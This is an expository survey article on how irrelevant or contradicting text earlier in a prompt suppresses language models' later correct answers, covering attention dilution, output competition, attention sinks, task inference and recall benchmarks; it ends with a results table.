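# Whether early context can suppress later task-relevant behaviour in language models

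## The question and the parts of a language model it involves

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, which may contain instructions, documents, earlier conversation and a question, it produces an answer one piece at a time. Text near the start of the prompt can make the answer to a later question worse, even when that text is irrelevant to the question. Several faults inside the model could cause this, and they call for different remedies.

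Yeh and Li (2026) report an extreme case in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*. They put 200 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, to Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. Given only the question, the model answered 150 correctly. Yeh and Li then added to the prompt one document that their search system had retrieved for a different question. On the questions it had previously answered correctly, the model now gave a correct answer in 1.7% of cases and a wrong answer in 0.7%, and declined to answer in the other 97.6%. To illustrate, they pair a question about who set fire to his guitar at the 1967 Monterey Pop festival (Jimi Hendrix) with an unrelated document containing gossip about film casting in 1961.

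The base version of Gemma3-27B, which was not trained as an assistant, still answered 89.4% of such questions correctly with an unrelated document present, so a network of the same design can still give the answers in that setting. Two other assistant models, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B, got 38.8% and 33.9% right on the questions each could answer unaided.

Early context is text that comes before the task in the prompt, or before the evidence the task needs. Suppression is a drop in correct, task-relevant behaviour that early context causes, measured against the same task without that context. The closed-book baseline is the model's answer when the prompt contains only the question.

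### From prompt to next word

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For each token $t$ in its vocabulary the model then computes a number, the logit $\ell_t$. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next:

$$P(t)=\frac{\exp(\ell_t)}{\sum_u \exp(\ell_u)}$$

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Many experiments report the logarithm of $P(t)$, the log-probability. The log-probability of an answer that spans several tokens is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens. It also shows shifts that are much too small to change the top-ranked token.

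*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of five open base models with up to 8 billion parameters, gives an example of such a shift. In its running example, putting the sentence "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. If every other logit stayed the same, that would divide the odds on Berlin by $e^{1.1}$, or about three. A probability of 90% would become 75%, and Berlin would remain the model's answer. Berlin's probability can also fall when its own logit stays the same, if the logits of other words rise.

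### Hidden states, attention and the causal mask

A language model converts tokens into logits through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models that Kukreja and colleagues used, has 32. Each position in the prompt has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds to it. The hidden state at the last position after the last layer determines the logits for the next token, so anything that influences the answer has to reach that position.

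Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at position $i$ computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$ that it can draw on. The score measures how well a "query" vector, which the head derives from the hidden state at $i$, matches a "key" vector that it derives from the hidden state at $j$. If the evidence for the answer sits at position $E$, its attention share is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores:

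$$a_i(E)=\frac{\exp(s_{iE})}{\sum_{j\le i}\exp(s_{ij})}$$

The share for evidence that spans several tokens is the sum of those tokens' shares. The head weights the information it takes from each position by that position's share, combines it, and adds the result to the hidden state at $i$.

Because the shares sum to one, any added text takes some of the total, though how much depends heavily on its scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence is a single token with a score of 4 and that ten other tokens score 0. The evidence then gets 85% of the head's attention. Adding 90 filler tokens that also score 0 cuts that to 35%. Adding instead one token that resembles the evidence and also scores 4 cuts it from 85% to 46%, about the same effect as 55 filler tokens. In a real model, added text can also change the scores, because early text can alter the hidden states from which later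 positions derive their queries and keys. A smaller share does not always matter, since another head may carry the same information.

The condition $j\le i$ under the sum is the causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. When a passage comes before a question, the passage's hidden states therefore don't depend on the question, but every token of the question can draw on the passage. Early text can thus interfere both by changing how the model represents the word "Germany" in the question and by competing for attention at the last position, where the answer forms. A passage that comes after the question can interfere only by competing for attention.

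The other component of a layer is the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately and plays a large part in recalling facts. Kukreja and colleagues adopt an account from Geva and colleagues (2023), in which the feed-forward layers at the position of the subject ("Germany") add information associated with that subject to the hidden state there. Attention heads can then carry the part needed to answer the question to the last position. When Kukreja and colleagues cancelled the feed-forward output at the subject's position in the early layers, the logit of the correct answer fell by 3.1 to 5.5, depending on the model. Because that output contains more than facts about the subject, the drop reflects the model's dependence on this whole step, not just on factual recall.

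### Stored, recalled and expressed knowledge

A language model stores what it learned in training, its parametric knowledge, in its weights. A prompt changes the model's hidden states but not its weights, so early context cannot erase a stored fact. It can keep the fact from entering the hidden states, which is a failure of recall, or keep a fact already in the hidden states from appearing in the answer, which is a failure of expression.

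Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) show in *Knowledge After Collapse* that a model can return to a correct answer after being pressed into accepting a false one. They took questions that Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, had answered correctly in two wordings, then pressed it for up to four turns to accept a false answer. In 46 cases where it did, they asked the question again. The model answered correctly 16 times with the whole conversation in context, and 42 times with a history that held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The early text in this experiment was a false correction, which is a much stronger influence than an unrelated passage. Similar differences in the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

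Recall can also fail without interference. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the passage it comes from, cut off just before the answer. They count it as known only if the model can usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which give the answer and ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, since success on one task is enough for encoding while knowledge requires success on all four questions. Still, a wrong answer to a bare question is poor evidence that a fact is missing from the weights. The result also shows that early text can help recall, because models given the original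 passage, typically about 100 words long, can supply facts that they cannot recall from the question alone.

A model's hidden states can hold a great deal of information that the model never expresses in its output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three open vision-language models of 7 to 11 billion parameters and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a piece of information from the hidden states. The probes recovered the colour, size and material of objects almost perfectly, whether or not the question had mentioned them. The logits of "yes" and "no" mainly carried information that could alter the answer, such as noise in the image. Leaving the other details out of the answer was not a failure, because the question didn't ask for them. A probe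 also shows only that information is available in the hidden states, not that the model uses it.

Facts that the prompt supplies need different treatment because the weights do not store them. Suppose a prompt states that Mary's locker code is 4417 and John's is 2096. To answer a later question about Mary's code, an attention head has to find the right number, so the hidden state at "4417" must encode that the code is Mary's. If it does not, later steps cannot use that link, even though the words are still in the prompt. For such facts, "loss" means that the model never encoded them at the positions where they were needed.

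### Six explanations for a drop in accuracy

*Attention competition* is the explanation that early text takes attention away from the text the task needs. For example, if a prompt opens with forty train times, the attention head that should retrieve the one relevant time might spread its weight over all of them.

In *output competition*, words copied from early text outscore the correct answer when the model chooses the next word. Language models tend to give higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, which researchers call contextual entrainment. For example, if a model is asked for Germany's capital after a passage on Bavarian beer that mentions Munich six times, it could score "Munich" above "Berlin" even though the passage never describes Munich as a capital.

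*Blocked recall* means that early text stops the model from bringing a stored fact into its hidden states. For instance, after a passage about computers, the feed-forward layers at "Germany" might no longer add the association with Berlin. Kukreja and colleagues found that the associations they measured at the subject's position stayed effectively unchanged when an irrelevant passage came first. This is evidence against blocked recall at this step in small base models given unrelated text.

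Early text can also lead the model to infer that a different kind of answer is wanted, which is a *changed reading of the task*. Given a document, a model may treat a general-knowledge question as a reading exercise and reply that the document doesn't contain the answer. The Gemma result fits this explanation better than the others, since the model hardly ever gave a wrong name and nearly always declined. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions about facts that each model had first shown it knew. With one to four irrelevant documents in the prompt, GPT-4o chose "unknown" in 50% of cases on one set of questions, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did so in 6%. When the instructions required the model to write down its own knowledge first,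 GPT-4o's figure dropped below 1%. However, that instruction changes more than the reading of the task, because it also adds a recall step before the answer.

*Shortened reasoning* is the explanation that early text makes the model reason less before it answers. A model that would normally work through a word problem in ten steps might write only two after a long preamble and then guess. This could considerably reduce accuracy on factual questions, since Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that a model has encoded but cannot produce directly. There is less direct evidence that early text shortens reasoning. Cheng and colleagues describe a question about the prey of a bat that shares a roost with an invented species, "Myotis lucifralis". Without any document, Llama 3.1-70B wrote that the name resembled that of a real bat and that bats eat insects,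 and it chose the moths. With a document about the invented species, it wrote that the information was insufficient and chose "unknown". However, that document was relevant to the question, and the model still wrote at some length before answering.

Finally, in *loss of knowledge*, the model lacks the needed information because it never learned it or never encoded it from the prompt. A model that never learned the name of a village's mayor will fail with or without a passage before the question. The closed-book baseline helps identify such cases, although a model may also fail it because it can't recall something it learned.

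More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Kukreja and colleagues identified a small set of heads in which an irrelevant passage drew attention away from other positions. The same heads then gave more support to words related to the passage and less to the correct answer. Support for the correct answer fell mostly because the question's own tokens contributed less. So attention competition and output competition can occur in the same head. A lower accuracy score is consistent with any of the six explanations, and distinguishing them requires further controls, such as neutral filler of matched length, and, where possible, measurements inside the model.

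Some of the changes that early context produces are correct behaviour. If a prompt opens with a novel in which Germany has moved its capital to Hamburg, the model should answer a question about the plot with "Hamburg". If the instructions restrict the model to a document that lacks the answer, it should decline to answer. Documents are also useful because they influence later output. In Kukreja and colleagues' example, "Germany's capital city is Berlin" raised Berlin's logit by 4.8, and "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, presumably because it shows what kind of answer to give. Yeh and Li found that declining to answer, which sharply lowered Gemma's score, also has a benefit. On questions that the model could not answer unaided, the base version with an unrelated document gave a wrong answer 65.4% of the time, while the assistant version declined in 98.1% of cases.

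## What theory predicts about early text and attention

Attention competition follows almost directly from the formula for attention share. Suppose the evidence is a single token. The prompt also contains $N$ filler tokens, each scoring $g$ below the evidence, and $r$ rival tokens that score exactly as high as the evidence. The evidence then has a share of

$$a(E)=\frac{1}{1+r+Ne^{-g}}$$

With a gap of 12, a filler token gets about 1/163,000 of the weight that the evidence gets, so 32,000 filler tokens still leave the evidence a share of about 0.84. One rival without any filler reduces the evidence's share to 0.5, as would about 163,000 filler tokens without a rival. Four rivals reduce it to 0.2.

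Whether a piece of text is a rival for attention depends on the attention head and the question. Suppose a prompt gives locker codes for Mary and John, and the question is about Mary's. A head that matches only on locker codes will score both codes alike. A head that also matches on the name will score John's code lower, so that code will compete less for attention, more like filler.

A gap of 12 is large for a typical head. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to Gemma 2B and 7B, two small open Google models, and measured the difference between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average difference was 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B. The gap between evidence and filler cannot exceed that difference, and with a gap of 6 the same 32,000 filler tokens would leave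 the evidence only about 1% of the attention. But some heads had much wider ranges, up to 14.8 in the 2B model and 32.7 in the 7B. The average is therefore a poor guide to the heads that find evidence, which may well be among those with the widest ranges.

This account would be in doubt if accuracy fell while the heads that retrieve the evidence still gave it their usual share of attention, or if restoring that share failed to restore the correct answer. The correlations so far support the account. Liu (2026) found in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that attention on the evidence predicted retrieval losses in five small open models much better than prompt length did.

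### Dilution in longer prompts

Veličković and colleagues prove that filler must win eventually if scores stay within fixed limits. Let every score in a head lie between $m$ and $M$. The evidence then contributes at most $e^{M}$ to the softmax, while all $n$ tokens together contribute at least $ne^{m}$, so no token's share can exceed

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{M-m}$$

This ceiling falls towards zero as the prompt grows. The proof also shows that such limits exist in any standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, because each layer turns a bounded set of vectors into another bounded set. If the highest and lowest scores differ by 5.7, no token can hold a tenth of a head's attention once the prompt passes about 3,000 tokens. If they differ by 12, the threshold is 1.6 million tokens. The theorem covers heads that attend to the whole prompt, but many models also have heads that attend only to a window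 of nearby tokens.

Evidence at the very start of the input has no protection from this. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, studied a task in which a small transformer must decide whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. In the network they built by hand, the deciding symbol gets an attention share of

$$\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+n-1}$$

where $c$ is its score advantage over the other positions and $n$ is the number of positions. The network answered correctly at every length they tried, up to 1,000 symbols, but its confidence sank towards 50%. It stayed correct only because the other positions contributed exactly zero to the output. In a variant where they contribute something, later symbols can outvote the opening one once $c$ is no larger than $\log(n-1)$. Transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained from scratch had much the same weakness.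 After training on strings of about 10 symbols, they did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000.

Multiplying every attention score by $\log n$ fixed this. With $c=1$, the opening symbol's share becomes $n/(2n-1)$, which never drops below one half, and networks trained with this change classified the long strings perfectly regardless of training length. Some practical systems use similar rescaling. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, list Qwen, a family of open models, as using a factor of $\log n$, and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context window, as using $(\log n)^2$. So developers can counter dilution by filler, at least in part. Rescaling doesn't help when a rival has the same score as the evidence, because the two scores remain equal after multiplication. If the rival scores slightly higher, rescaling increases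 its advantage over the evidence.

Theorists disagree about how fast the rescaling factor has to grow because they model the scores differently. Chen and colleagues study tokens whose similarity to one another stays roughly constant as the prompt grows. In that model, the critical factor is proportional to $\log n$. Well below it, a token attends to everything almost equally, and well above it, only to itself. If the scores are instead independent draws from a normal distribution, the top scores get closer together as the prompt grows, and the critical factor is proportional to $\sqrt{\log n}$. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives a third rate, $n^{2/(d-1)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors that the head compares. Between a thousand and a million tokens, the factor doubles under the $\log n$ rule, grows by 41% under the $\sqrt{\log n}$ rule, and grows by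 only 11% under the third rule with vectors of 128 numbers. Under all three rules, a fixed factor eventually becomes too small, but none of them shows whether this happens at the prompt lengths people use. If accuracy stayed stable as neutral filler was added, that would be evidence against dilution over the range tested, even if dilution occurs in the limit.

### The strongest of many distractors

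Distractors in real text vary in how closely they resemble the evidence, and adding more of them makes it more likely that one will score very high. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turn this into a bound on accuracy. They assume $N$ distractors whose scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and evidence whose score is at most $\gamma$. They also assume the model can use the evidence only if the evidence's share of attention reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, accuracy is at most $a_0$, the level expected from guessing or prior knowledge.

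If the threshold is one half, a single distractor that scores above $\gamma$ is enough to push the evidence below it. The probability that no distractor does so is $\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)^N$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. This gives

$$A_N\le a_0+(1-a_0)\,\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)^N$$

for the accuracy $A_N$. Suppose the evidence scores three standard deviations above the average distractor. All the distractors stay below it with a probability of 87% if there are 100 of them, 26% if there are 1,000, and practically zero if there are 10,000. To keep accuracy high, the evidence needs a margin that grows at least as fast as

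$$\gamma\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$$

That is about $3.0\sigma$ for 100 distractors and $4.3\sigma$ for 10,000.

The theorem's margin is a minimum, because the proof considers only the strongest distractor and ignores the combined weight of the rest, which can matter more. If $\sigma=1$ and the scores enter the softmax unscaled, 10,000 such distractors together weigh as much as a single token with a score of about 9.7. The evidence would need that same score, more than twice the theorem's margin, to receive half the attention.

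Ghaffari and colleagues checked the assumptions on two open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, by measuring how much attention whole sentences received. In Gemma, the scores were not normally distributed at any length they tested. In both models, the scores were clearly not independent when the prompt held 100 distractor sentences. The strongest distractor still averaged about as many standard deviations above the middle as the formula predicts, except in Gemma at 50 sentences, where the average was 4.2 instead of the predicted 2.8. Many kinds of data would produce maxima of roughly the predicted size, so this agreement only weakly supports the model of attention.

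A retrieval test on Gemma-3-4B suggests that $N$ should count only statements that compete with the evidence. The model had to find a sentence stating a secret code. It found the code every time among up to 400 unrelated sentences, and among up to 100 sentences that gave numbers under other labels, such as "backup code". When the distractors repeated the evidence sentence word for word with a different number, accuracy fell to between 0% and 7%. Among 50 distractors, one such copy cut accuracy to 67% and two cut it to 33%, in 15 trials each. However, nothing in the wording then identified the right code, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess, and would have been right 50% of the time with one copy and 33% with two. The results for unrelated and relabelled sentences are more informative, since they show that dozens of superficially similar statements need not compete with the evidence.

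### Why the opening of a prompt may have an advantage

Nothing in the softmax itself favours early text. Wu and colleagues (2025) link position bias to the causal mask, and a simple calculation shows how the mask could produce it. Treat each position as a point in a graph, with arrows to the positions it can draw on. Every route through the layers leads backwards or stays where it is, and the first position can draw only on itself. Now let each position spread its attention evenly over everything it can see. After one layer, each token in a prompt of $n$ tokens makes up $1/n$ of the mixture at the last position. In the next layer the last position draws on hidden states that already contain earlier text, so token $j$ contributes

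$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

Suppose a model has two attention layers and no residual connections, and each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the first token then contributes 5.2% of the output at the last position, the fiftieth 0.7% and the last 0.01%. As the number of layers grows, the first token's contribution approaches 100%.

In real models, each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, which slows this drift. Trained attention heads also weight positions by content and distance instead of attending evenly. The calculation therefore describes a starting tendency that training can strengthen or overcome. Under it, early text can influence the answer through many routes, but that influence need not be harmful.

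In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) show that training strongly affects which part of a list a model favours. They trained two sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models trained to recall the whole list in any order tended to begin with the first item, while those trained to recall only the last few items favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks at once recalled the middle of the list worst.

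Salvatore and colleagues also trained two other kinds of network to recall whole lists. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time, favoured the beginning as well. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list. These results fit the idea that one-way reading creates an early advantage, although the networks differ in other respects. The recurrent network's result also suggests that this advantage can arise without a causal mask.

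Moving a passage within an ordinary prompt tests whether the harm it does depends on an early-position advantage. If the passage does as much harm between the evidence and the question as it does at the opening, the harm does not depend on that advantage.

### Attention sinks

Much of the attention to the start of a prompt may be unrelated to what is written there. In many heads, the first token receives most of the attention although it carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A plausible explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is visible from every position.

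Salvatore and colleagues tested whether sinks do anything useful. They looked for heads in which the first token received more than 80% of the attention on average, then disrupted the entire layers containing those heads. The GPT-2 models became worse at recalling whole lists, most of all at the first item but also throughout the list. Their recall of the last few items hardly changed. The disruption had little effect on the Llama model's recall of whole lists. Disrupting a whole layer removes much more than the sink, so this experiment alone cannot establish what the sink does.

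A narrower experiment on GPT-2 Small disrupted attention to one position at a time. Disrupting a position inside the list harmed recall of that item and its immediate neighbours. Disrupting the first token harmed recall across the whole list. Every list opened with a start marker, so the first token was presumably that marker, not a list item. The marker seems to support retrieval in general, perhaps by giving heads a harmless place to put excess attention.

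A sink can also hide competition from anyone who looks only at raw attention shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives 80% of its attention to the sink, 15% to the evidence and 5% to everything else. Adding competing text that scores as high as the evidence would lower the evidence's raw share only from 15% to 13%, but its share of the attention outside the sink would fall from 75% to 43%.

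An experimenter can distinguish an attention sink from attention to early content by keeping the first token fixed and changing the passage after it. If the first token receives the same share of attention whatever the passage contains, that share is not evidence that the passage is competing for attention. If a passage suppresses the answer without changing the sink, it must do so through something other than the sink.

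### Repeated words as cues for recall

Early text can also change an answer while the question keeps all of its attention. One such account treats the model as an associative memory. Its weights store how strongly each word in the prompt suggests each possible answer, and attention adds up the suggestions:

$$\ell_t=\sum_j a_j\,m(t,x_j)$$

Here $a_j$ is the share of attention on position $j$, and $m(t,x_j)$ is the strength of the association between the word at that position and the answer $t$. Researchers call the resulting errors context hijacking, because added words can alter what a model recalls without changing any fact.

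A prompt might repeat "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" before asking which city the tower is in. In a simple model, each word adds to an answer's logit its strength of support for that answer multiplied by its share of attention. If the tower's name supports "Paris" with a strength of 10 and gets 40% of the attention, Paris has a logit of 4. If the word "Chicago" supports itself with a strength of 8, one mention with 20% of the attention gives Chicago a logit of 1.6, and the model answers Paris. Three mentions with a combined 60% give Chicago a logit of 4.8, and the model answers Chicago. The tower's name still gets 40%, because the extra attention to "Chicago" comes from words that supported neither city. The word "not" has no effect in this model because it isn't specifically associated with either answer. A real model has many layers, which can combine "not" with the words that follow,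 so it won't necessarily make the same mistake.

This is a form of output competition, but it is broader than contextual entrainment. A passage about Lake Michigan and Wrigley Field could raise the probability of "Chicago" without using the word, because the association comes from the passage's overall subject. Attention heads that only copy words from the prompt could not produce that effect.

If cueing by the early text explains the errors, they should lean towards words associated with that text and become more common as those words are repeated. Errors unrelated to the text would count against this account, as would a drop in performance that stayed the same when a passage about Chicago was replaced with one about gardening. Yeh and Li's Gemma result fits the account poorly because nearly all the failures were refusals. Kukreja and colleagues found that an irrelevant passage weakened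 the contribution of the question's own tokens, so cueing can't be the whole explanation in small base models.

### Inferring the task from the opening

A prompt rarely identifies its task completely, so a model has to rely on clues, and the opening text is one of them. The theory of task inference describes the answer as a mixture over the tasks that the prompt might represent:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,P(y\mid k,x)$$

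where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $k$ a possible task. Early text can change the weight on each task, $P(k\mid x)$, without affecting how well the model would do any of them.

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a bare question being from a general-knowledge quiz and 10% to it being from a reading exercise. It gives the stored fact 95% of the time in a quiz and 5% of the time in a reading exercise whose document lacks the fact, so it answers the bare question correctly about 86% of the time. Now put a document before the question, and suppose documents are 50 times as common before reading exercises as before quiz questions. The odds of a quiz fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 50, and the rate of correct answers drops to about 19%, even though the model can recall the fact as well as before and pays no less attention to any of the evidence.

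Training should then matter a great deal, because a model learns during training which openings go with which tasks. This fits the gap that Yeh and Li found between the assistant and base versions of Gemma3-27B. The formula describes behaviour but not how the network carries out the inference, which may well involve attention to the document.

Task inference is a very flexible explanation, because for any wrong answer one can imagine a task that would make it right. A useful test therefore has to specify the expected answer in advance, such as a refusal after a document or a fictional answer after a story. The test can also add an instruction such as "The passage is unrelated; answer from general knowledge." If the model still fails as often, it is much less likely that the passage changed how it interpreted the task. If a passage of random words harms performance as much as a document does,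 the inferred task is probably not the cause, because random words give little reason to expect a reading exercise.

### Answer options that come before the passage

The causal mask can also limit a model when every part of the prompt is relevant. For example, a multiple-choice prompt might list two dates, 1912 and 1921, then give a passage about a bridge that opened in 1921, and end by asking when the bridge opened. The model computes the hidden states of the two options without access to the passage, so those states cannot encode which option the passage supports.

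If the options come after the passage, the hidden state at the option "1921" can draw on the matching date in the passage, and the last position then only has to find the option with the match. If the options come first, their hidden states cannot draw on the passage. The last position can still attend to the whole prompt, but later positions must retrieve the date from the passage and compare it with the options in whatever layers remain.

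This can happen without any fall in attention share and without competing text. The limit should largely disappear if the prompt repeats the options after the passage, and it should be weaker in a model with a bidirectional encoder. If the drop in accuracy persisted with the options repeated, it would need another explanation.

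## Recall of known facts after an unrelated or contradicting passage

To test whether a passage suppresses known facts, researchers usually take the facts that a model gets right in the closed-book baseline and ask about them again with a passage in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in 2024 on six models, from the small open model Qwen 2-7B to o1-preview.

A fact was kept as known if the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about it, such as whether cats prey on fish. This filter is lenient. If a model knew 60% of the facts and guessed between two options on the rest, a quarter of the facts kept would be lucky guesses. Offering "unknown" as an option presumably made guessing less common.

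How much a small model appears to know depends heavily on how knowledge is measured. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), some small models almost never produced the right name when completing a sentence about a book's author or a company's founder. Yet they gave the right name a higher probability than a random one at least half the time in every category. Guessing would also be right half the time, so the lowest of these scores do not establish that the model knew anything.

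### Unrelated documents

In Cheng and colleagues' test, the irrelevant documents for one set of questions, ConflictQA, concerned the same kind of fact as the question. For example, before asking who wrote *The Program*, the prompt described the novelists Anna Todd and Cormac McCarthy. A model could easily treat these documents as search results that failed to answer the question. The prompt also included an instruction to choose "unknown" if the model could not answer.

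Even the mildest instruction asked models to combine the documents with their own knowledge, but every model except o1-preview still chose "unknown" on 48% to 81% of the ConflictQA questions. A firmer version added a note after the question that the information was not sufficient and that the model should use its own knowledge. This lowered the range to 13% to 42%. o1-preview chose "unknown" on 6.1% of the questions with either instruction.

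The strongest instruction, which added a recall step before the answer, brought every model below 5%. It also assured the model that it had the knowledge, and its prompt placed the documents after the question instead of before it, so they could not change how the model represented the question. The drop could therefore come from any of these changes. The firmer note is a cleaner comparison because it kept the original order, and its results show that a sentence or two of instruction can remove much of the effect.

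A model that stops choosing "unknown" may still choose a wrong answer. With the stronger instructions, most models answered about 80% of the questions with irrelevant documents correctly, so they still failed to use about a fifth of the knowledge that had passed the filter.

Irrelevant documents reduced accuracy much less when the answer was in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues gave three models a fact they could not have known, either alone or with one to four irrelevant facts. Adding the irrelevant facts changed GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 79.8% to 78.8% and Llama 3.1-70B's from 86.8% to 87.8%. Only Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell much, from 71.1% to 65.6%. The larger models seem to have been able to ignore irrelevant text when the prompt contained the answer, yet they often failed to use their own knowledge when it did not. If irrelevant text simply distracted them, their accuracy should have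 fallen in both cases.

Text that was relevant but incomplete had a similar effect. Some questions about invented species required one fact from the prompt and one from the model's own knowledge. Llama 3.1-70B chose "unknown" on 24% of these with no document, on 63% when the prompt supplied the first fact, and on 0.1% when it supplied both. Cheng and colleagues read 200 of this model's failed answers to questions it had answered correctly without the document. In 93.5% of them, it had relied on the document and the answer options, often claiming that the information was insufficient. They suspect, but did not test, that the cause is training, where typical examples reward answering either from a supplied text or from memory but rarely from both.

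An instruction can cause the same failure without a passage. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports a test of six models with a prompt that told them to answer only from supplied facts but stated that no facts were available. Their answers scored 0.035 on F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well an answer matches the correct one. On the same questions, they scored 0.299 when the prompt allowed other knowledge. The models were following instructions, so the low score is not a fault. But an experimenter who gives such an instruction only when there is a passage could easily attribute the instruction's effect to the passage.

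### Passages that contradict the stored answer

A model is often right to change its answer when a passage contradicts it. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) took questions that open models such as Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B had answered wrongly and added a real document containing the correct answer. The models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. They were more likely to keep it if it also appeared in the document, which looks like contextual entrainment favouring the stored answer.

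A change in the model's answer counts as suppression only if the task calls for the stored answer. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested this in *Task Matters* by using the same facts in five tasks. The model had to copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, give both its own answer and the passage's, or reconcile two passages that disagreed.

They also varied how believable the contradiction was. If a model initially attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to debris from an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction might be that the planet's gravity made them, and an implausible one that a dance party did. They checked a model's initial answer more strictly than Cheng and colleagues did, requiring the model to accept that answer and reject its rival across several wordings.

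When the instructions told models to ignore everything in the prompt and answer from their own beliefs, a plausible contradiction still had a large effect:

| Model | Agreeing passage | Implausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 71.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 62.5% | 48.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 51.4% | 18.4% |

The figures are the share of answers that matched the model's own belief. They probably overstate the damage, because the baseline is the question with a passage supporting the right answer, not the question alone. The passage also came between the question and the answer options, so it was not strictly early context. Many of the questions have more than one defensible answer, so a model that switched to the plausible alternative broke the instruction but did not necessarily state a falsehood.

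A firmer instruction did little to make Mistral-7B rely on its own knowledge. When the passage contained a plausible contradiction, the model gave its own answer 15% of the time under a neutral instruction and 23% of the time when told that it "MUST strictly and exclusively" use its own knowledge. The content of the passage mattered more. Adding an explanation of why the contradicting answer was correct reduced Mistral-7B's score from 18.4% to 6.4% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 48.5% to 28.1%. Repeating the original passage to about the same length lowered scores less, so length alone can't explain the drop.

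Sun and colleagues also analysed the subset of items that a model had answered correctly with an agreeing passage. Their published figures for this subset look like running averages across the conditions. Those for OLMo2-7B are 100, 50, 33.3 and 25, which is what one perfect score followed by three zeros would produce. Mistral-7B's figures are 63.5% after a plausible contradiction and 45.3% after an implausible one, which taken at face value would mean that implausible contradictions did more harm. If they are running averages, its real scores were about 27% and 50%, and plausible contradictions did more harm in this subset too.

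### One false sentence before the question

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested more recent models with much shorter passages. The study made 9,970 calls to five models, using 450 questions from PopQA, a collection of questions about people and creative works. In the simplest condition, the prompt was one false sentence followed by the question, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film and then a question about who directed it. A longer, two-turn version began with the question alone and the model's own answer. The user then wrote "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and repeated the question.

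The total also includes 1,000 calls that varied the instructions on 100 of the questions. One version told the model to rely only on the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

| Model | Bare question correct | False answer, sentence first | False answer after own answer: obscure facts | False answer after own answer: well-known facts | False answer when told to use own knowledge |
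|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

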